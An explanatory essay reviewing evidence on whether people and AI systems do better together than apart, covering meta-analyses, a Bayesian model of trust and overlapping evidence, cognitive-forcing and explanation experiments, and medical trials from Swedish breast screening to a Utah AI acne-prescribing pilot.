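The 2024 meta-analysis detected no benefit from explaining the AI's answers, but AutoAnalysis associates explanations with greater augmentation. Explanations may persuade people to accept more of the AI's answers. This would raise people's scores when the AI was usually right, even if they became no better at spotting its mistakes.

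In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examine the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and offer a different account. They recorded whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, g was +0.30, though its interval includes zero and it rests on only 24 effect sizes. Explanations may be more useful to people who can find out when similar explanations were wrong. None of the experiments randomly assigned the feedback, so this too is an association.

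### A case where people added something

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the baker's flour problem. In a classroom game, 69 participants decided how much stock to order without knowing future demand. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. Each suggested order came from a conventional formula, and in some versions a language model could revise the suggestion. Participants played three rounds, each under a different arrangement, in random order.

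| Who decided | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing the language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision improved on the language model, partly by stepping in when it failed to detect that a shipment had been lost, but people who only gave occasional guidance did not. This resembles the difference between being in the loop and being on the loop, although the result comes from a single game. The experiment also had no group that worked without the formula, so even the people working alone had some mechanical help.

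An average gain can hide losses for some people. Baek and colleagues could not observe the same person playing the same round with and without the language model, but they could calculate the minimum share of people who did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. Suppose 60 per cent of people with the model earn more than $100, only 20 per cent of people without it do, and the model alone earns $90. At most 20 per cent of people would have passed $100 without the model, so at least 40 per cent must do better with it than either would alone. From the real scores, the researchers estimated that this minimum was between 30 and 60 per cent of participants, depending on the round.

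### How much weight the averages can bear

The inventory game is less of an exception than the averages suggest, because results vary widely between experiments. In the 2024 meta-analysis, chance differences between samples account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in synergy, and the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95 per cent lie between roughly −2.4 and +1.9, and about two in five are positive. Similarly, 44 per cent of the raw accuracy comparisons in decision tasks favoured the pair. A hospital or law firm would therefore learn little about its own case from the average of −0.23. AutoAnalysis found similarly high variation.

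The systems studied are also old. Margondai and colleagues point out that the 2024 figures mostly describe simple classifiers that predate today's leading language models. AutoAnalysis reduces this problem but does not remove it, because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers. The Procter & Gamble experiment, for example, took about two years to appear in a journal. Newer models could change the result in either direction, because they might communicate better with people but also raise the score that a pair has to beat.

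AutoAnalysis depends on AI agents reading papers correctly. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. The second model agreed with 90 per cent of the initial screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions after a full reading, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is encouraging, but even if 30 papers contain no errors, up to about 10 per cent of all the papers could. The second model could also have missed errors by making the same mistakes as the first.

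A bigger weakness is that few researchers measure the AI alone, so only 9 per cent of the effect sizes in AutoAnalysis allow a test of synergy. It is probably easier to run an AI by itself on multiple-choice questions than on a long project with a client, so the experiments that do measure it may leave out some of the work where people contribute most. The augmentation estimate of 0.53 may also be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which could be because disappointing small experiments tended to go unpublished.

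Comparing the pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone may slightly exaggerate the loss. When a person and an AI are about equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in a small experiment, and the pair is then compared with a score that is partly luck. This can explain little of the loss when the AI is much better than the person.

Finally, the tasks are short. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis had one session with no practice or feedback, and the median number of cases was 30. A lawyer who has used the same system for a year may have learned that it handles deposits well and fire clauses badly, but a crowdworker has about 15 minutes to learn anything similar. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals about its accuracy. Long use could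 also make people careless or less skilled, which neither meta-analysis measures.

### Is "the better of the two" a fair standard?

A law firm cannot choose the better of its lawyer and its AI unless it knows which is better. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that researchers can establish that people and AI do better together than either alone only once they have the correct answers. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes up a related proposal to judge collaboration by the information available at the time of the decision.

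The standard compares average scores over a whole task, so the firm does not need to know in advance whether the lawyer or the AI is right about each clause. It could test both on 100 old clauses with known faults and see which finds more. But the results go out of date when the AI changes, and such a test is impossible where nobody ever learns the right answer.

How much this matters depends on how often the firm would pick the stronger party. In the earlier example, the stronger party scored 80, the weaker one 60 and the pair 75. A firm that picks the stronger party with probability *q* can expect a score of 60 + 20*q*, which exceeds 75 only when *q* is above 75 per cent, so a firm that was guessing would do better to use the pair. In the 2024 meta-analysis, always choosing the AI would have picked the stronger party for 67 per cent of the effect sizes. Comparing the pair with the AI alone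 gave a g of 0.30 in the pair's favour, with an interval that just includes zero. The objection therefore has some force for those experiments, because pairs were at least competitive with always choosing the AI, the simplest policy for replacing people.

An organisation could use an AI's confidence, which is available before anyone knows the right answer, to decide which cases to send to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used a test set of 952 questions and looked separately at 122 on which the AI had low confidence. The AI alone answered 37.7 per cent of these correctly, and three ways of combining people with AI all did better than either alone.

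These 122 questions also illustrate another of Ferrario and colleagues' criticisms, that two poor performers can achieve synergy by doing better together than either does alone, yet still perform poorly. Even someone who always chose correctly between the person's answer and the AI's would have been right only 53.3 per cent of the time.

In other ways the standard is too lenient, because it ignores the time and money that collaboration takes. If a lawyer spends 40 minutes raising the AI's score from 85 to 86, the pair has achieved synergy, but the baker may not want to pay for the extra clause unless it is an important one, such as the clause about fire.

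## When does adding a person help, and when does it hurt?

A lawyer checking an AI-drafted lease can improve it only if she has evidence the AI lacks and gives the AI's opinion the right weight against her own. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They argue that whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone depends on the AI's accuracy, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has (the overlap), and how the person combines the two opinions.

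### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the lawyer has to decide whether the fire clause is safe to sign, and starts with no view. The wording resembles a clause a court once struck down, which by itself makes the odds 4 to 1 that this one is unsafe. But the landlord's insurer has approved it, which by itself makes the odds 3 to 1 that it is safe. The two pieces of evidence are independent, so she multiplies their odds, gets 4 to 3 that the clause is unsafe, and refuses to sign.

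The AI then reports odds of 3 to 1 that the clause is safe. If its only evidence is the insurer's letter, she has learned nothing. But if she treats the report as new evidence and multiplies again, she gets odds of 9 to 4 and signs. This mistake, called correlation neglect, is to treat two sources as independent when they share evidence, so that the shared evidence counts twice. Economists had already found it in financial decisions and voting, according to *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), which presents an earlier version of the same team's model.

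In *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, Life Science Network's reprint of an MIT press release, Amine Bennouna compares the problem to an echo chamber, where the AI repeats what people already think and makes them more confident. The comparison describes their confidence well, but in the model, an AI that agrees with someone never changes their answer, so all the lost accuracy comes from disagreements like the one over the fire clause. Agreement still does harm when doubt would have been useful, for example if a less confident radiologist would have ordered another scan.

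### When the person, the pair or the AI does best

Kong and colleagues consider a question with two possible answers, each equally likely at the start. The person and the AI each gather evidence and turn it into odds. Their model uses the logarithm of the odds, so independent pieces of evidence are added instead of multiplied.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| τ_H | The strength of the person's evidence: how far, on average, their log odds favour the correct answer |
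| τ_A | The strength of the AI's evidence |
| λ | Overlap, from 0 (the AI's evidence is all new to the person) to 1 (none of it is) |
| β | Trust: the weight the person gives the AI's log odds, where 1 means taking them at face value |
| Φ | The function that converts a distance along a standard bell curve into a probability |

Someone working alone with evidence of strength τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)). A strength of 0.4 gives 67.3 per cent, 1 gives 76.0 per cent and 3 gives 89.0 per cent. A person who ignores overlap adds β times the AI's log odds to their own, and the pair's accuracy is:

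Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)) )

The numerator measures how far the combined evidence points towards the truth on average, and the denominator measures how much that evidence varies. Overlap appears only in the denominator, in the term 2βλτ_A, because a shared clue that happens to be misleading is counted twice.

Comparing this formula with the accuracy of each party alone gives two thresholds:

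- The pair beats the person alone when τ_A > τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β.
- The AI alone beats the pair when τ_A > τ_H × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ).

When β and τ_H are both 1, the pair beats the person if (1 + τ_A)² > 1 + τ_A + 2λτ_A, which simplifies to τ_A > 2λ − 1. If the overlap λ is 0.5 or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so even a very weak AI helps.

The person should work alone if the AI's own accuracy is below the first threshold, and the AI should work alone if it is above the second. Between the two thresholds, the pair does best. With β and τ_H still at 1 and an overlap of 0.3, the pair does best with any AI less than 86.2 per cent accurate by itself. With an overlap of 0.9, it does best only if the AI's own accuracy is between 73.6 and 76.8 per cent, which is close to the person's 76.0. The pair does best in even fewer situations if one answer is much more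 likely at the start, as with a rare disease.

The table applies the formula to a person with evidence of strength 1 who takes the AI's opinion at face value and ignores overlap. The last column shows the result for someone who knows the overlap and weighs both opinions perfectly.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Pair, ignoring overlap | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI (τ_A = 0.4), λ = 0.9 | 76.0% | 67.3% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
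| Weak AI (τ_A = 0.4), λ = 0.3 | 76.0% | 67.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Strong AI (τ_A = 3), λ = 0.3 | 76.0% | 89.0% | 88.0% | 89.0% |

The same weak AI lowers the person's accuracy when the person already has most of its evidence and raises it when most of that evidence is new to them. When the overlap between their evidence is 0.9, raising the AI's own accuracy from 59 to 65 per cent lowers the pair's from 75.4 to 75.1 per cent, because the person then counts more evidence twice.

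With the strong AI, the pair does a point worse than the AI alone, and even an ideal combiner would beat the AI by less than a tenth of a point. The person can add little because the AI already has nine-tenths of what the person knows. The AI has a strength of 3, and although 70 per cent of its evidence is new to the person, the other 30 per cent amounts to 0.9, while the person has only 1 in total. An ideal combiner would give the person's opinion a weight of 0.14 and the AI's 0.96, whereas a person who ignores the overlap gives both a weight of 1.

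### A test with real conversations

Kong and colleagues tested their ideas on data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). Chang and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to answer multiple-choice questions about maths, physics and moral scenarios. Participants could discuss the questions with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's models would compare with people.

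Some participants had to answer each question alone before using the chatbot. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of before-and-after answers from 315 of these people, using only cases in which the chatbot recommended a definite answer. People were right 61.2 per cent of the time alone and 82.4 per cent of the time with the chatbot, a large augmentation effect.

People using a chatbot did not clearly do better than the chatbot alone. People who used GPT-4o scored 85.1 per cent, while its recommendations were right 88.4 per cent of the time. People who used Llama scored 79.5 per cent, while its recommendations were right 78.7 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o improved people's scores by 8.1 points more than Llama did, and about 93 per cent of that difference came from how often each chatbot was right. People responded to good advice in much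 the same way whichever chatbot gave it, and the same was true of bad advice.

The researchers estimate trust at 0.285, meaning that people gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the ideal weight. They still followed GPT-4o's advice in 70 per cent of the cases where they disagreed with it. The estimate compares their behaviour with each chatbot's record over as many as 50 attempts at the same question, but participants saw only one conversation. Some of the apparent undertrust may reflect their lack of access to that record.

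The data do not test the model's most surprising prediction, that a weak AI can make people perform worse. At a trust level of 0.285, this can happen only if overlap is above about 0.86. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates of overlap are 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. A second method gives 0.48 and 0.37, which reverses the order but is still far below 0.86. The thresholds assume that people ignore overlap completely. The results rule this out but cannot establish how aware of it people were. The researchers decided which arrangement was best by comparing scores directly, so the exact thresholds remain untested.

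Leaving out conversations without a definite recommendation also hides another way people lose accuracy. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself but that people using it got wrong. The chatbot had given the correct answer in only 36 per cent of those conversations. In the others, more trust would not have helped, since the chatbot gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a different question or left out important information.

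Conversation can also improve the AI's evidence. GPT-4o gave people the correct answer in 49 per cent of conversations about questions that it nearly always got wrong alone but that people using it got right. The model leaves out both effects because it treats the AI's evidence as fixed before the conversation starts.

### How much trust is best?

In the model, only people who allow for overlap correctly should always take a well-calibrated AI at face value. For people who ignore overlap, the best level of trust depends on the AI, as the worked example shows.

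| Trust (β) | Weak AI (τ_A = 0.4), λ = 0.9 | Strong AI (τ_A = 3), λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 75.2% | 88.0% |
| 2 | 73.7% | 88.8% |

Undertrust protects people from the weak AI because, although they count the shared evidence twice, they give the second count little weight. With the strong AI, the same caution leaves them 4.7 points worse off than if they took it at face value. Teaching all staff to be sceptical of AI, or all of them to trust it, would therefore suit only some of a company's systems.

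Kong and colleagues used the ChatBench data to simulate better-calibrated trust. Whenever a person and a chatbot disagreed, a rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the chatbot's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the chatbot in about 92 per cent of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 per cent, still just below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because people could read Llama's reasoning and reject bad arguments, while the rule used only the confidence and the record. Encouraging trust therefore seems most useful when the AI is strong. With a weaker AI, it may be better to help people judge individual answers.

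### Making people think first

Designers can try to improve that judgement with cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

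In the plain designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
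| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people's success more than tripled if they were forced to think, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs that forced people to think worked about equally well, so deciding first has not been shown to work better than waiting 30 seconds.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that forcing lowered people's accuracy by roughly five points when the AI was right. On that estimate, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with the fire clause.

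People also gave their lowest ratings to the designs that did most to reduce overreliance, which is a problem for companies that choose designs by customer satisfaction. When the researchers scored answers on both the ingredient and its replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited significantly on meals the AI got wrong.

A later experiment suggests that the kind of thinking people are asked to do matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing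 both was no better and may have been worse. People thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their preferences again did not match what worked best.

### What explanations do

Explaining an AI's answer seems a more natural remedy, since a person who can see the reasoning should be able to spot a bad argument. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), in studies where 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. In many earlier experiments the AI had been much more accurate than people, so Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the two were about equally accurate.

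Every version of the pair did better than either the person or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time, the AI 84 per cent and the pair 89 per cent. This fits Kong and colleagues' model, in which a person and an AI of equal strength always do better together unless their evidence overlaps completely. The participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, and earned bonuses that they could not get by copying the AI, so the conditions favoured collaboration.

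Explanations did not detectably add to these gains. On beer reviews, pairs scored 89 per cent when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88 per cent when the person also saw highlighted words supporting the answer. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve scores either.

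The book reviews were a partial exception, because people who saw explanations did better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors taught participants to be more careful.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same basic effect for the fluent explanations that chatbots write. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared chatbot responses. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, although this result comes from only three such explanations, which the researchers did not assign at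 random.

A chatbot can usually write a persuasive case for a wrong answer, so a persuasive case is weak evidence that the answer is right. Sources are more useful if people open them, because a source cited for a wrong answer is less likely to support it. For the lease, a link to the court's ruling on fire clauses would probably help the lawyer more than another paragraph of reasoning.

### Supplying what people lack, and dividing the cases

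All these methods are meant to change how people use an AI's answer. Kong and colleagues also suggest changing the AI, by training it to supply what people lack instead of what they already know. In the worked example, reducing the overlap from 0.9 to 0.3 raised the pair's accuracy from 75.2 to 78.0 per cent without making the AI more accurate. For the lawyer, this might mean an AI that searches planning records she never sees and leaves the standard wording to her.

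Making the AI larger will not necessarily reduce its overlap with the person. If a lawyer knows 30 of the 100 facts that bear on a lease and the AI picks up facts at random, she will already know about 30 per cent of the AI's facts, whether it has 20 or 80. In the ChatBench data, overlap seemed to vary by subject, from about 0.20 in maths to almost none in moral reasoning, so the benefit of reducing it would vary too.

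In the model, the person weighs the AI's evidence correctly, however unfamiliar it is. In practice, shared knowledge helps people check an argument, and a lawyer may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar planning record is relevant. An AI that reported only what she didn't know would be harder for her to supervise.

Letting only one party decide each case also avoids counting evidence twice. The model supports withholding the AI's opinion when the AI is weak and its opinion mostly redundant, showing it when the person and the AI together do better than either alone, and leaving the decision to the AI when it is strong enough. Amin and colleagues describe related methods called learning to defer, in which an algorithm selects cases to pass to a person without sharing the AI's opinion about them.

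Suppose a lease agency has 60 routine clauses and 40 unusual ones. Its AI is 95 per cent accurate on the routine clauses and 60 per cent on the unusual ones, while its lawyer is 85 per cent accurate on the routine clauses and 80 per cent on the unusual ones. The AI alone would get 81 of the 100 right, and the lawyer alone would get 83. Sending the routine clauses to the AI and the unusual ones to the lawyer would get 89 right. Even if the agency sent a quarter of each kind to the wrong one, it would still get 85.5 right on average.

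Deferral works only if someone can sort the cases by kind beforehand and knows how well each party handles each kind. A lawyer who sees only unusual clauses may also come to perform differently from one who sees every clause. Kong and colleagues warn that mistakenly recommending automation could do harm in fields such as medicine and hiring, and say their advice needs extensive testing in each field before it is used.

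### Does automation win in the end?

Kong and colleagues call automation "inevitable" as AI improves. If there is any overlap and people ignore it, the second threshold is finite, so a sufficiently strong AI will do better alone than with a person. Amin and colleagues say, more carefully, that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving while people's use of it stays the same.

People who learned to combine the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, but they might still lose their jobs. In the example with the strong AI, they would get about one more question right in every 2,000 than the AI alone, and few clients would pay for a lawyer's time to gain that. The claim that automation will eventually be more cost-effective is therefore more robust than the claim that it will be more accurate.

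The argument about accuracy also holds overlap constant as the AI improves, so the AI gradually acquires everything the person knows. At an overlap of 0.3, the AI has all of the person's evidence once its own evidence is 3.3 times as strong as the person's.

But the AI may never learn some of what the baker knows, such as what her landlord told her this morning. If it grows stronger by gaining evidence she doesn't have, the overlap shrinks. By the same formula, if the AI never acquires more than half of the person's evidence, a person who takes it at face value will always improve on it, however strong it becomes. The improvement can be tiny, though. With an AI of strength 10 that has 40 per cent of the person's evidence, the pair scores 98.8 per cent and the AI alone scores 98.7.

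Adding a person who has private knowledge can still hurt if they give the AI too little weight. At the level of trust estimated from ChatBench, a person working with an AI would do worse than the AI alone once its evidence was about 2.3 times as strong as theirs, even if the two shared no evidence. The person would have useful evidence to add but would too often overrule the AI when it was right.

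The model also assumes that the AI reports its evidence accurately. If an AI reports 99 per cent confidence on questions it answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, people are right to discount what it says, and the thresholds that depend on accurate reporting no longer apply.

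## What has keeping people in the loop done in medicine and driving?

Most of the experiments described so far scored people's answers to prepared questions. In hospitals and on roads, researchers can count missed cancers, failed treatments and injuries instead.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second sees the first one's assessment. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace much of that second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to AI-supported reading.

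*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes cancer screening in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. Earlier studies had found that the top tenth contained 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers that screening detects. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so a person still looked at every image.

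The radiologists could see the risk score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the images before turning the marks on. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1 per cent for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
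|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first four rows come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading and found 29 per cent more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms.

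Detecting more cancers does not always make screening better, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive and which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

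The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent and narrowly did so, but they did not establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts, but chance could explain a difference of 11.

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. There were 76 of those, of which 53 were invasive and 23 had not spread beyond the place where they started, and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have turned up at the next screening, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others may never have needed treatment. Longer follow-up should help to show how many women benefited.

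Even so, this is strong evidence that AI can help people, since one radiologist with AI usually did the work of two without a detectable loss of safety. The trial cannot show whether adding a radiologist improves on AI alone, because no group had its mammograms read only by AI. It also tested the risk scores, marks and recall instructions together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The clinics used one type of machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Jessie Gommers says the study does not support replacing health professionals. Many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method. England is running a larger trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

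### When a better AI did not help radiologists

Giving radiologists an accurate AI does not by itself make them more accurate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays either alone or with the AI's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

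The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18 per cent closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists'. Reading with AI also took about 4 per cent longer. Clinical histories, by contrast, reduced the average error by 4 per cent. The AI had never seen these histories, so the radiologists had useful information that it lacked, but their average accuracy still did not improve with its help.

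The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI's prediction that a condition was absent was confident, and got worse when its prediction was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes that also appear in Kong and colleagues' model. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where 1 is full weight. They also double-counted information that both they and the AI had drawn from the X-ray.

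Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts this patient's risk at 15 per cent. From the same shadow, the AI estimates 35 per cent. If the AI used no other information, she should stay at 15. But 35 per cent is well above the average of 10, so she treats it as further evidence of disease. With the weights the researchers estimated, she would raise her figure to about 25 per cent.

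The researchers then calculated who should read which X-ray if radiologists kept behaving this way. Under the best policy for one common finding, the AI would read the clear cases, and radiologists who could not see its prediction would read most of the uncertain ones. Few cases would go to a radiologist who could see the prediction. Even if missing a diagnosis were extremely harmful, people would read only about half of the X-rays.

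The experiment used old cases and software from 2019 that was given only the image. The specialists' opinion is an imperfect standard, though the results held when the researchers defined the standard in other ways. Radiologists would probably have less to add to a newer AI that could also use clinical histories.

The Swedish trial instead used AI to decide how many people read each mammogram, which saved labour even if no radiologist became more accurate. Radiologists also looked at the images before seeing any of the software's marks, and about 70 per cent of the examinations had low risk scores, which resemble the confident negative predictions that helped in the chest X-ray experiment. These differences could explain the better result, but so could the different disease, software and measure of success. A trial that randomly assigned several ways of using the same AI would show whether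 the way it is used makes the difference.

### Doctors with language models

Diagnosis from a patient's story is harder to divide between clinicians and AI than mammogram reading is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the two kinds of task separately and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an early trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), which gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Doctors with a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Like the members of the public in Bean and colleagues' trial, the doctors who used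 the model gained little of what it could offer.

A later trial by the same group had a better result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage a patient's care, which involves weighing risks and preferences as well as naming a disease. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the result was augmentation without synergy, like the average result in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses.

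Tests on written cases overstate a model's performance, because someone has already questioned the patient and selected the relevant facts. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence from realistic settings as limited and mixed. Two studies in Kenya followed real patients.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company that worked with OpenAI. Clinicians did the work, and the tool, AI Consult, checked their notes during each visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a likely mistake, and only red required the clinician to look at the tool's concern before going on.

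Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. When GPT-4.1 reviewed visits in the same way, the reductions were larger, at 19 and 22 per cent, which is a reason for caution about studies that use AI to grade AI. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

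A randomised trial in 16 Kenyan facilities also found no clear benefit to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed 9,691 people treated by 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not fully qualified doctors. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had a language model and 2.0 per cent of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial found no sign that the AI was unsafe.

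The Kenyan results leave room for a modest benefit from avoiding errors, which could still matter to a health service with millions of visits. About 98 per cent of these patients did well in either group, many of them presumably with illnesses that pass whatever the clinician does. To reliably detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.7 per cent in the share who did not do well, researchers would need about 32,000 patients in each group, and more to allow for many patients sharing a clinician. Neither study had an AI treat patients alone, so neither measured what the clinician added.

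### Letting doctors step back in Utah

A pilot in Utah does let an AI treat patients alone, after a period of close supervision. Since 5 October 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health has been able to prescribe for adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the app chooses from eight creams and gels. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of review:

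| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Reviews every prescription before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Reviews prescriptions each week, after they have gone out |
| All later patients | Checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month |

The physician is in the loop only during the first stage. After that, reviews can reveal a pattern of mistakes but cannot stop the prescriptions that contain them. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, along with how often the app and the reviewing physicians agree.

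This design is meant to reduce human review as evidence accumulates. If doctors always had to approve every prescription, the app would save them much less time. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, argues in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that dermatologists should spend that time on melanoma instead. The likely side effects of the creams are redness, dryness and peeling, so a mistake will usually do little harm.

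But small numbers of patients provide limited evidence. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With no errors in 500, the upper limit is 0.6 per cent. Later checks may also miss rare mistakes. If the app treats 1,000 people in a month and gets five prescriptions badly wrong, a physician who checks 100 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five.

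Agreement with physicians is also an ambiguous measure. A physician who sees the app's choice first may just accept it, and when they disagree, the physician may be wrong. The state could learn more by asking physicians to choose a treatment for a sample of patients before seeing the app's answer, then comparing how those patients' skin responds to each choice.

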